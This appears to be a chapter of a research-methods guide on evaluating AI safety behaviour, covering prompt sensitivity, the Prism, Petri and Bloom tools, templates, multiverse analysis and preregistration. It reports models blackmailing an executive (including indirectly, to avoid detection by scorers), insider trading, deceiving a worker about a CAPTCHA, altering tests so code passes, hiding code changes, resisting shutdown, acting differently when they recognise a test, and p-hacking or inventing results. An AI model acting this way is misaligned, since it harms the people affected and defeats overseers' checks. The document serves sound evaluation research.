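Once researchers publish a scenario, later models may train on it. In an insider-trading scenario by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, a model managing investments receives an illegal tip while under pressure to improve its results. In a 2026 follow-up, researchers wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each one 100 times on several models. Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 30% of runs with slightly shorter versions and 0% with much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run.

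The follow-up argues that publication created a blind spot around the original text. The rates for Llama and Qwen show that one published prompt can badly misrepresent how a model handles a situation, but the evidence that training data caused the blind spot is weaker. Rewordings of about the same length as the original also raised the violation rate, so the models were not responding only to the exact text. A much shorter version may leave out some of the pressure on the model, even if its basic meaning is the same. Claude 3 Haiku, released only months after the scenario appeared, also did worst near the original length. A more direct test would compare versions of one model trained with and without the published text.

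Exposure could also make a model look safer than it is, if the model learns to recognise a famous test and behave well on it. Järviniemi and colleagues found a small sign that models pick up such cues. The most capable models behaved slightly differently when the prompt used a label for private reasoning that is common in published alignment tests. In later training experiments, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly because both had finished pretraining before the blackmail study came out. Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour on the original blackmail tests. A follow-up to that study tested agents in a broad range of simulated workplaces, where they altered records and hid a change to a program's code, among other failures.

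### Prism and the study of evaluations

Prism, a research tool by Louis Thomson, uses AI agents to study evaluations themselves. One agent proposes explanations for a result, and three others look for suitable prompt changes, run them and compare the transcripts. Before each experiment, the first agent must write down competing hypotheses. When it removes a sentence, it can also test a placebo, a neutral sentence of the same length, to check whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect.

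Thomson ran Prism on the blackmail scenario with GPT-4.1. The original prompt tells the model that working independently is a strength and that it should not wait for confirmation. Removing these lines seemed to reduce blackmail from 85% to 62.5%, according to a program Prism wrote to scan the replies. But a second check on 25 replies from each condition found that the model had used the affair as leverage in all 50. The form of the blackmail may have changed, since direct threats fell from 80% to 56%. With so few replies, chance could explain that fall, so Prism then tested it against a placebo. From the full investigation, Thomson concludes that small changes to the prompt can make GPT-4.1 blackmail the executive indirectly, for example by asking an ally to do it.

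The scenario's own scoring misses this. One of its two measures counts a reply as blackmail only if the model contacts the executive and threatens him. The other also requires an email containing "blackmail" or "leverage", words a careful blackmailer would avoid. A change that made the model subtler would therefore look like a safety improvement. The judge in a later paper, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), counts veiled threats as blackmail but still requires the model to contact the victim directly.

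## Generating prompts from templates and testing many versions

When researchers rewrite a prompt by hand, the new version often differs from the old one in several ways. The shorter insider-trading prompts, for example, may also have put less pressure on the model. Templates let a researcher change one thing at a time, and running many templates shows how much a result depends on any one of them.

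### A template with slots

A template is a fixed piece of text with slots that a program fills from lists. This invented one tests whether a model obeys an order to shut down:

> {Name} from {team} writes: "Please {order}." You have {number} tasks left. Do you (A) {first answer} or (B) {second answer}?

With 20 names, 10 teams, 15 numbers and two ways to arrange the answers, the program can write 6,000 prompts for each command. The command is "shut down" in one set and "carry on" in the other, so every prompt has a partner that differs only in that slot. Linguists call two such prompts a minimal pair. Both commands are two words long, but a researcher who plans to use activation patching should also check that they have the same number of tokens, so that every later word keeps its position. "Stop" is answer (A) in half the prompts and (B) in the other half, so a preference for one letter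 cannot look like obedience.

Length, format, topic and answer position therefore can't explain a difference between the two sets, but the words in the slot still can. Every prompt in the first set contains "shut" and none in the second does, so a word-count classifier like Noël's would separate them perfectly. A probe could also rely on that word without detecting anything about shutdown in general, and adding more names and teams would not prevent this. The researcher needs several phrases for each order, including some that share words across orders, such as "shut down now" and "never shut down", and should test the probe on phrases absent from its training data.

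The template also stays fixed. All these prompts quote a named colleague and ask for a lettered answer, so in Clark's terms they are a single stimulus. A researcher could write eight templates, build the probe on six and test it on the other two. Wu and colleagues found that two groups of templates for one grammatical task had almost entirely different circuits, which a researcher who held out only names would have missed.

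Researchers in language processing developed these methods to find out whether models had learned a task or a shortcut. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and training on both sets together, known as counterfactually augmented data, largely fixed this. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which experts create by making small changes to existing test examples that usually change the correct answer. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published the same year, used templates to generate such tests in bulk. It also included changes that should *not* affect the answer, such as replacing one place name with another.

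### A shared counterfactual in MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied templates to interpretability in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in a sum. For the indirect-object task, they used 43 templates with lists of 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects, and checked that every name was a single token in all their models. They divided the templates and words into four separate groups, for discovering circuits, tuning methods, public testing and private testing. Researchers can use the public test freely but must submit their circuits to an online portal for a private score. A circuit that works only for certain names or sentence frames should therefore do worse on the private test.

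Every prompt comes with a fixed set of counterfactuals:

| Task | Types of counterfactual | Original prompt | Example of a counterfactual | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8 | Nick and John … Nick offered a nail to | Nick and John … Bob offered a nail to | No name repeats |
| Arithmetic | 7 | The sum of 27 and 64 is | The sum of 21 and 60 is | The last digits no longer carry |
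| Colour questions | 9 | Options A, B, C and D | Options 1, 2, 3 and 4 | The answer's symbol |
| School science questions | 4 | Correct answer at D | Correct answer at B | The answer's position |

The circuit scores for the indirect-object task use the counterfactual in the first row. Mueller and colleagues call it ABC, but it differs from the prompts usually given that name, which Wang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues replaced all three names, while MIB keeps the first two, so patching affects only the detection of a repeated name. Two studies could therefore both report results "with ABC prompts" but measure different things.

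If two teams each choose their own counterfactual, a difference between their scores could come from the counterfactuals rather than the methods. Sharing a counterfactual rules this out, but a method can also score well because it uses the same counterfactual as the test. One of MIB's scores measures the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's across many circuit sizes, so 0 is the best possible score. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a fast approximation to patching scored 0.03 when it used MIB's counterfactuals and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected the version with counterfactuals to score better because it is more similar to the test.

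They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the same task, so they could check directly whether each method found the right edges. In that model, the version with counterfactuals did slightly worse than the version with average activations, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.78. This suggests that much of the counterfactual version's large advantage in GPT-2 came from matching the test, though a gap this small in one model doesn't show that average activations are better.

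A researcher should also check that the model can still do the task on the altered prompts. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model answered every colour question correctly with the letters A to D, but only 52% with randomly chosen letters. If the model fails on a prompt, its activations on that prompt may not contain the information the researcher wants to trace.

### Running many defensible prompts

Multiverse analysis extends this from a few controlled changes to all the reasonable versions of a study. The researcher first lists the choices, such as wording, answer format and system prompt, and the options for each that could pass peer review. Short and colleagues also recommend checking whole combinations, since two reasonable options may not work together. For example, an instruction to reply with one letter makes no sense after an open-ended question.

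They also distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones. For example, shutdown orders from an operator and from an anonymous user are both defensible but not equivalent, so a study of obedience to operators should leave out the orders from anonymous users. A researcher investigating why published studies disagree might keep both.

The researcher then runs every combination, or a random sample if there are too many, and reports all the results. A specification curve plots them from lowest to highest and marks the options behind each one, so readers can see whether a particular wording produces all the high scores. The last step is to calculate how much of the variation comes from each choice. A common measure is

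$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{choice}}}{SS_{\text{total}}},$$

where $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of squared distances of all results from their overall mean. $SS_{\text{choice}}$ is the same sum after replacing each result with the average for its option. These invented scores show the share of shutdown orders that a model obeys:

| | Lettered answer | Free-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polite order | 60% | 70% |
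| Curt order | 90% | 80% |

The mean is 75% and the total sum of squares is 500. The two wordings average 65% and 85%, so wording accounts for 400 of the 500, a share of 80%. The two formats both average 75%, so format has a share of zero, even though changing the format moves every result by 10 points. The remaining 20% is the interaction between wording and format. A researcher who reported only the separate shares might wrongly conclude that format does not matter.

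Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied this approach to language models that stand in for survey respondents. They varied the model, its persona, the question framing, the system prompt style, the number of examples and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Their grid had 2,592 combinations across six models, and they tested 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans went in the same direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, framing explained 16.0% of the variance and the choice of model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

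On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the partisan gaps were also 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as those among real respondents. The direction of the gaps was therefore robust to the prompt, but their size was wrong. Comparing prompts with one another cannot reveal an error they all share, so a result that holds for every version still needs to be checked against outside evidence.

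*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues) built a much larger grid from ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. It varied the option labels (6 versions), the separators between options (7), their order (6), the instruction wording (13) and whether the prompt included worked examples (2), which gives 6,552 versions of every question. Running 7,800 questions on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters produced about 250 million predictions.

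Across thousands of versions of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, OLMo, on a common-sense benchmark ranged from 1% to 99%. These extremes are a poor guide to the effect of a typical change. Some versions always list the correct answer first, so a model that favours the first option would score close to 100% on them regardless of what it knew. When Habba and colleagues averaged over all the other features of the prompt, different wordings of the instruction changed the accuracy of another model, Mistral, by 8 points.

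Some of the effects depended on the model. OLMo did best when Greek letters labelled the options, while Mistral did better with two other kinds of label. With the original prompts, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its own average in 35 of 57 subjects, so those prompts overstated its typical accuracy. Worked examples made accuracy less sensitive to the other choices, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points in several datasets.

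### Prompts written by language models

A template can vary only what its slots contain, while a language model can write whole scenarios, with new characters, companies and emails, much faster than a person can. Two open-source tools that Anthropic released in 2025 work this way. In Petri, the researcher writes a seed instruction, such as a request for a scenario in which a coding assistant learns it will be replaced. An auditor model then writes the system prompt and the user's messages. According to Anthropic, the auditor also invents tools and their results, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

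*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring one behaviour in more depth. It starts from a seed file that describes the behaviour and specifies the models and settings. One model proposes scenarios, another plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge scores the conversations. The researchers took only a few days to develop tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models.

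A set of scenarios can be less varied than its size suggests. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, for example, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. Results from all 50 may be little more informative about new situations than results from the ten alone.

The choice of generator also affects what the scenarios contain. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. Results also depend on which model conducts the conversation. In one test, the researchers told a model to become steadily more enthusiastic. On a ten-point scale, it scored on average about six points higher than an ordinary model when the other models conducted the conversations, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did.

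Gupta and colleagues also ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when judging. The rankings agreed more across different numbers of example conversations (Kendall's W = 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement) than across different levels of reasoning effort for the models running the test (W = 0.38). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every setting, while the order of the other three varied. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to cite the seed file with every Bloom result, and warn that Bloom cannot guarantee a change of exactly one word, so templates remain the better way to build minimal pairs.

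Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes 181 seeds. A model's score for a behaviour depends on how many of the seeds could bring it out, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary", so it recommends comparing models instead of interpreting the scores alone. But the mix of seeds can reverse a comparison, as the mix of fraud and hate-speech requests did in the invented red-teaming example. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on older models that misbehave more readily. This helps researchers find seeds that work, but could favour scenarios that exploit those models' weaknesses.

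Generated scenarios can also look artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model a Petri conversation alongside a real one and asked which was the test. The judge mistook the Petri conversation for the real one only 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised this to 32.8%, and the judge less often cited the conversation being "too clean". However, the added realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered software tests to make its code pass. The artificial cues may not have affected this behaviour, or the remaining cues may have been enough for the model to recognise a test.

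Better materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a shutdown scenario, even real materials fooled the judge almost 0% of the time. Rewriting the seed raised the rate to 15.0%, and combining the rewritten seed with real materials raised it to 19.3%. The same judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests, so some scenarios might look like tests however well the auditor writes them.

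Making a scenario more realistic can also change what it measures. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, which together cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations and found that the opportunities for such actions had become less obvious and that some models had missed them, so the lower scores did not necessarily reflect better behaviour.

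Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Petri 3.0 was released in May, when the non-profit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development. According to Anthropic, this version integrates Bloom, and an add-on called Dish can run tests with a model's real system prompt and scaffold.

### What a list of prompts can represent

These prompts are not a random sample of real use, so a model that resists shutdown under 30 of 36 prompts does not necessarily have an 83% chance of resisting in a real company. Short and colleagues similarly argue that a statistical result is no more likely to be correct if it appears in most of a multiverse, because its frequency depends on which analyses the researcher included. Testing many prompts can show whether a conclusion holds under changes that should not matter, but estimating how often a behaviour occurs in practice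 requires a sample of real conversations.

Researchers also choose which prompts go on the list. They could make a fragile result look robust by adding 30 near-copies of a favourable prompt, or make a solid result look fragile by including prompts that nobody would use. Short and colleagues suggest compiling the options from a systematic review of earlier studies, or asking independent experts for one version each. For evaluation awareness, this would mean collecting wrappers from other research groups, which would answer the complaint that Noël wrote all 36. It would not remove bias shared by the whole field, but readers could see where the options came from.

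A complete grid is expensive to run. DOVE took about 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost over $25,000 to rent, and Habba and colleagues considered commercial models too expensive to test on that scale. But a random sample of 260 of the 6,552 versions would include about 20 with each of the 13 instructions, and about 130 with and 130 without worked examples. This could be enough to detect large average effects, though not to measure every interaction. Similarly, when Habba and colleagues looked for the best prompt on a limited budget, picking the best option for each feature of the prompt separately worked better than picking the best complete prompt they had tried. The second method became reliable only after tens of millions of predictions.

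### How a small team should spend its budget

A team can do the easiest checks before running any model. It can write down its claim, ask colleagues which other prompts or counterfactuals they would accept as tests of it, and train a classifier on word counts to see whether the wording alone predicts the labels.

The first model runs should go to different templates, with only a few fillings of each. Suppose a model obeys half of all shutdown orders on average, but the rate varies between templates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With $T$ templates and $m$ independent runs of each, the standard error in points is about

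$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{T} + \frac{49^2}{Tm}}.$$

The 49 is the approximate standard deviation of a single yes-or-no result within a template. If the team spends 600 runs on one template, the standard error is 10.2 points, although ignoring the variation between templates would give only 2.0. Spreading the same 600 runs evenly over six templates reduces the standard error to 4.5 points, and spreading them over thirty reduces it to 2.7. For a circuit or a direction, the equivalent is to try a second counterfactual or contrast set before adding prompts to the first.

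Next, the team should randomly vary the answer format, the system prompt and other details across those templates, which adds few runs. If a judge model scores the replies, a second judge can score the same replies without any new conversations. Extra fillings are worth adding only when noise within templates is the larger part of the error. For a narrow claim about wording, the team can leave generated scenarios until last, because somebody has to read the conversations and preferably repeat the test with another generator. A team studying how agents behave in long tasks would need generated scenarios sooner.

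If the result reverses among the first six templates by more than noise can explain, testing more fillings will not support the general claim. The team should use the rest of its budget to find out which difference between the templates causes the reversal.

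## Preregistering prompts and analyses

A researcher who tests thirty prompt templates can publish only the six that gave the clearest result. Preregistration should prevent this. Before seeing any data, the researcher files a public, time-stamped record of the hypothesis, the materials and the planned analysis, and readers can later compare that record with the paper.

### What the record has to fix

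A record that says only "we will test whether the model resists shutdown" leaves open most of the choices that have changed results in other studies. This invented registration for a shutdown study closes them:

| Item | What the researcher registers | What the researcher could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All 600 texts, or the program, word lists and random seed that produce them | Drop wordings that give unwelcome results |
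| Model | The exact version, system prompt and temperature | Switch to the model with the largest effect |
| Exclusions | Rerun an unreadable reply once, then drop it; abandon the model if over half are unreadable | Discard inconvenient replies as faulty |
| Judge | The judge model's version and its full prompt | Reword the judge's prompt until the rate moves |
| Main comparison | Obedience to operators minus obedience to anonymous users, averaged over templates | Report whichever comparison shows a difference |
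| Failure | A difference below 5 points counts against the hypothesis | Explain a null result away |

A random seed is a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices, and is unrelated to the seed prompts used in red-teaming. Registering the seed may not be enough to reproduce prompts written by a language model, because commercial models don't always repeat their output exactly. In that case, the researcher should generate all the prompts and register them before running the tested model on any of them.

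The exclusion rule in the table comes from *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The paper adapts the standard form of AsPredicted, a public registry, to studies that use language models.

### A pilot that leaves no trace

Preregistration offers less assurance in language model studies than in drug trials, where nobody can see the results before patients have taken the drug. A researcher can run all 600 registered prompts the evening before registering, for pennies, delete the replies, and then register a prediction that matches them. The registration has a genuine date and comes before the run in the paper, but it is little evidence that the researcher made the prediction without seeing results.

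Repeating a preregistered experiment doesn't reveal that the researcher chose its prompt for producing a high rate. Suppose that 20 wordings of a scenario make a model lie at rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest rate will typically be about 39%. If the researcher finds that wording in an unreported pilot, registers it and runs it 1,000 times, the paper will report a rate of about 39% with a margin of error of 3 points. The registered run corrects for luck in the pilot, but further runs with the same wording will also produce rates near 39%.

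Automated research makes secret attempts even easier. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a dataset and a hypothesis and let each agent do the whole analysis. The three hypotheses concerned bias in football referees' red cards, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether television news ties people's ideology more closely to their policy views. Each agent had one of five personas, ranging from a sceptic that expected the hypothesis to be false to a confirmation-seeker instructed to p-hack.

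A separate model audited all 4,946 runs and excluded a third of them for faults such as invented results. It excluded 57% of the runs by the p-hacking persona and 21% of those by the sceptic. Among the runs that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed between these two personas by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. These gaps show how far a persona can push the conclusions, but they don't measure its usual effect, because few human researchers would give such blunt instructions.

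Every agent also had to report the same prespecified quantity. Registering only the hypothesis and the main comparison would therefore have left the agents just as much freedom in the analysis. On the programming data, for example, the p-hacking agents removed outliers much more often. Bertran and colleagues warn that when defensible analyses take so little effort to produce, somebody can easily publish the most convenient one, sometimes without meaning to.

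An AI agent that writes and tests prompts could discard hundreds of scenarios in an afternoon. A useful preregistration would have to include the agent's instructions, the number of runs, and a rule for combining the results of every run.

### Testing on models that do not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study before the model it will test is released, because researchers without early access cannot secretly pilot the study on that model. They first explored 11 configurations, each a prompt together with its settings, on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One configuration's prompt told the model to consider evidence for the answer the researcher wanted, while another configuration changed only the temperature. On 25 March 2026 they registered the procedure and a rule for deciding which future models would count. The first eligible model, Grok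 4.20, came out six days later.

Both tasks had known answers. In one, the model classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public chatbots did not exist yet, so the researchers treated every review as human. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days, and chose the day with fewer calories, which was the second day in about half the pairs. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews "AI", or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

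| Configurations | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on GPT-5.4, the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, also worked on Grok 4.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Worked on Grok 4.20 or a later model that had a successor | 2 | 11 |
| Of these, also worked on the next model | 0 | 3 |
| Worked on any of the 20 models that had a successor | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, also worked on the next model | 6 | 12 |

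Six of the seven hacks failed on the first eligible model. The count of seven depends on GPT-5.4, which the registration had not listed as a pilot model. Starting from GPT-5.3 instead makes little difference, since five configurations worked on that model and none of those five worked on Grok 4.20.

The five later models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. On the peer reviews, no configuration reached 3% with any of them. On the diaries, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave too many unusable answers, but at least one configuration passed 53% with three of the other four models. Anyone free to search for a configuration after a new model's release could therefore still hack the results. This is why Thomas and colleagues reject the suggestion that researchers could wait for a newer model without registering anything.

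Across all the models, 73% of the diary hacks failed on the next one, but about 76% of all the diary results in the paper fell below the threshold. A hack that worked on one model was therefore barely more likely than any other configuration to work on the next. This is good for the protocol, since a researcher gained almost nothing by picking a winning configuration. It also suggests that many of the hacks were luck. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Only two diary results reached the 59% that a conventional significance test on 100 pairs would require, and neither stayed that high on the next model. The peer reviews give better evidence that some hacks transfer between models, since 26% of the hacks there worked on the next model, while only 12% of all peer-review results passed the threshold.

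The safeguard did not appear to hide real effects. When the researchers built real differences of various sizes into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. Somebody who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only about ten days for an eligible release.

The protocol suits some kinds of safety research better than others. Thomas and colleagues use the model as a measuring instrument, so any competent model will do, but safety researchers are often studying the model itself. If one model blackmails an executive and its successor doesn't, the prompts may have exploited a quirk of the first model, or the developer may have trained the behaviour away. Researchers can use a future model to test whether a scenario works on models in general, but not whether a claim about one existing model is true.

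### Held-back prompts and labelled analyses

For a claim about existing models, researchers can hold back some of the material instead. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this in testing whether models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers asked twelve models how often each would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the answers with rates measured in nine evaluations. They also asked the models the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

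They tuned the questions on one part of each evaluation, except for one evaluation that they kept out of the tuning entirely. They then wrote down 13 expected outcomes, with numerical limits and the wording they would publish if an outcome failed, and scored the remaining parts once. Nine outcomes held as written, including the main claim that asking a model about itself predicts its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Another outcome, a ranking of the evaluations, held in part.

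The other three did not hold:

| Expected outcome | While tuning | On held-back material |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers fit their own behaviour better than other models', mainly on two evaluations | Correlation higher by 0.21 and 0.17 | −0.11 and +0.03 |
| Measuring behaviour on invented scenarios predicts better if their author has seen the real questions | Correlation higher by 0.22 | −0.01 |
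| Leading models describe themselves no better than smaller ones | Not applicable | +0.02, but too uncertain to rule out an improvement of 0.05 |

The first two would have looked like discoveries in a paper that used all its material at once. But nine out of thirteen is not a general measure of reliability, because some limits were easy to meet. One required a correlation of at most 0.17, and the result was 0.03. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models understate their own harmful behaviour more than that of AI agents in general, and they label this finding as partly an analysis they added after seeing the results.

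*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) goes further and marks every post hoc analysis with a dagger. The paper is about explanations of the features that sparse autoencoders find inside a model. Researchers grade an explanation by showing a language model short texts with some tokens marked and asking whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The program that builds one widely used set of these tests usually marks more tokens in the texts where the answer should be "no". A rule that only counts the marks, and is given the number to expect in those texts, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

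While looking through the results, Chen found another rule that needs no such hint and scored 0.905. A rule found this way might have scored well by luck, so Chen froze it, registered a new test and tried it on 500 features not used to find it. It scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. An appendix lists the registered analyses with their outcomes, the departures from the plan and the unregistered analyses. It discloses that Chen never ran one registered comparison, with a current language model.

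### Dates that outsiders can check

Chen plans to release the registrations only when the paper is published, while Blandfort and Pawar keep theirs in their code repository. Readers of either paper have to trust the authors' claim that the registrations came first.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter way to lock the plan for a study of how models reason about invented laws of physics. One file holds the predictions, the exact prompts, the pass criteria and the scripts for judging the replies. Its header contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits even one character. An automatic check rejects any edit that doesn't match the hash. To correct a mistake, Zhang makes a new version and keeps the old one.

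This protects against quiet edits, but a hash does not show the file's creation date. The owner of a repository can write a new file after seeing the results, compute a new hash and backdate the entry. If the repository was private at the time, no outsider has an earlier copy to compare. With a public registry such as AsPredicted, a third party records the date. A researcher who wants to keep prompts out of training data could post only the hash publicly and release the file later, which would give outsiders both the date and a way to check the contents.

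Even with a reliable date, researchers can register ten versions of a study and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that another registry, OSF, makes registrations public after an embargo.

### What Evaluation Cards ask developers to disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public website that gathers test results for AI models and shows what is missing from each report. The paper lists what developers and other evaluators should disclose, based on a review of 52 papers. The list covers the test's goal and what it measures, scoring rules, held-out data and pilot runs, settings and any changes made along the way, access to the data, and later maintenance. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, and the site gives no grades.

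The site does not collect everything on the list. Researchers seldom publish details of pilot runs or commitments made in advance, so Reuel and colleagues rely on a linked preregistration for those. The field for that link was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some may still have been preregistered, since the site fills most of its fields automatically from existing sources.

Much simpler information was also missing. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a minimal list needed to repeat the test, most often the maximum reply length or the temperature. The list doesn't include the text of the prompt, so even a result reported with every listed setting may omit the prompt's wording. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers had given none of the basic settings and the outsiders about 17% of them. In 94 of the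 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold, and without the settings readers often can't tell why.

### Exploration and confounded data

Preregistration may seem a poor fit for a field where researchers find some of their most important results by accident. Nobody could have preregistered that GPT-4 would claim poor eyesight to get a CAPTCHA solved. Plans also go wrong, as when Gringras, who preregistered the scaffolding study, had to replace a set of questions that turned out to measure the wrong thing.

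But a registration restricts only the test that a paper presents as confirmation. Thomas and colleagues' protocol begins with a pilot in which the researcher may try anything. Researchers can also change a registered plan if they disclose the change. One of Chen's registered methods failed on 21 of 100 trial texts, so Chen changed a setting before the full run and reported it. The remaining drawback is that researchers cannot explore the prompts they hold back. The objection would be stronger against a journal that refused all unregistered work, including single cases that show what a model can do.

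A more serious limit is that preregistering a study does not remove confounds from its data. Suppose a researcher registers a test of some explanations on the items that Chen examined, follows the plan exactly and gets a score of 0.84. The researcher could have scored higher by counting the marks, without reading any of the explanations, so the result is weak evidence that the explanations are good. A registered study of evaluation awareness would have the same problem if it used the 400 prompts that Noël separated by their word counts.

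A result doesn't necessarily depend on a confound in the data, so researchers can register a test of whether it does. When Chen rebuilt the items so that both kinds of text had similar marks, the counting rule fell to chance (0.499), while the accuracy of a Llama model that read the explanations changed by only 0.001. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation and the same model fails to beat that rule when it reads a shuffled explanation. A researcher could register both conditions and count missing either one as a failure.
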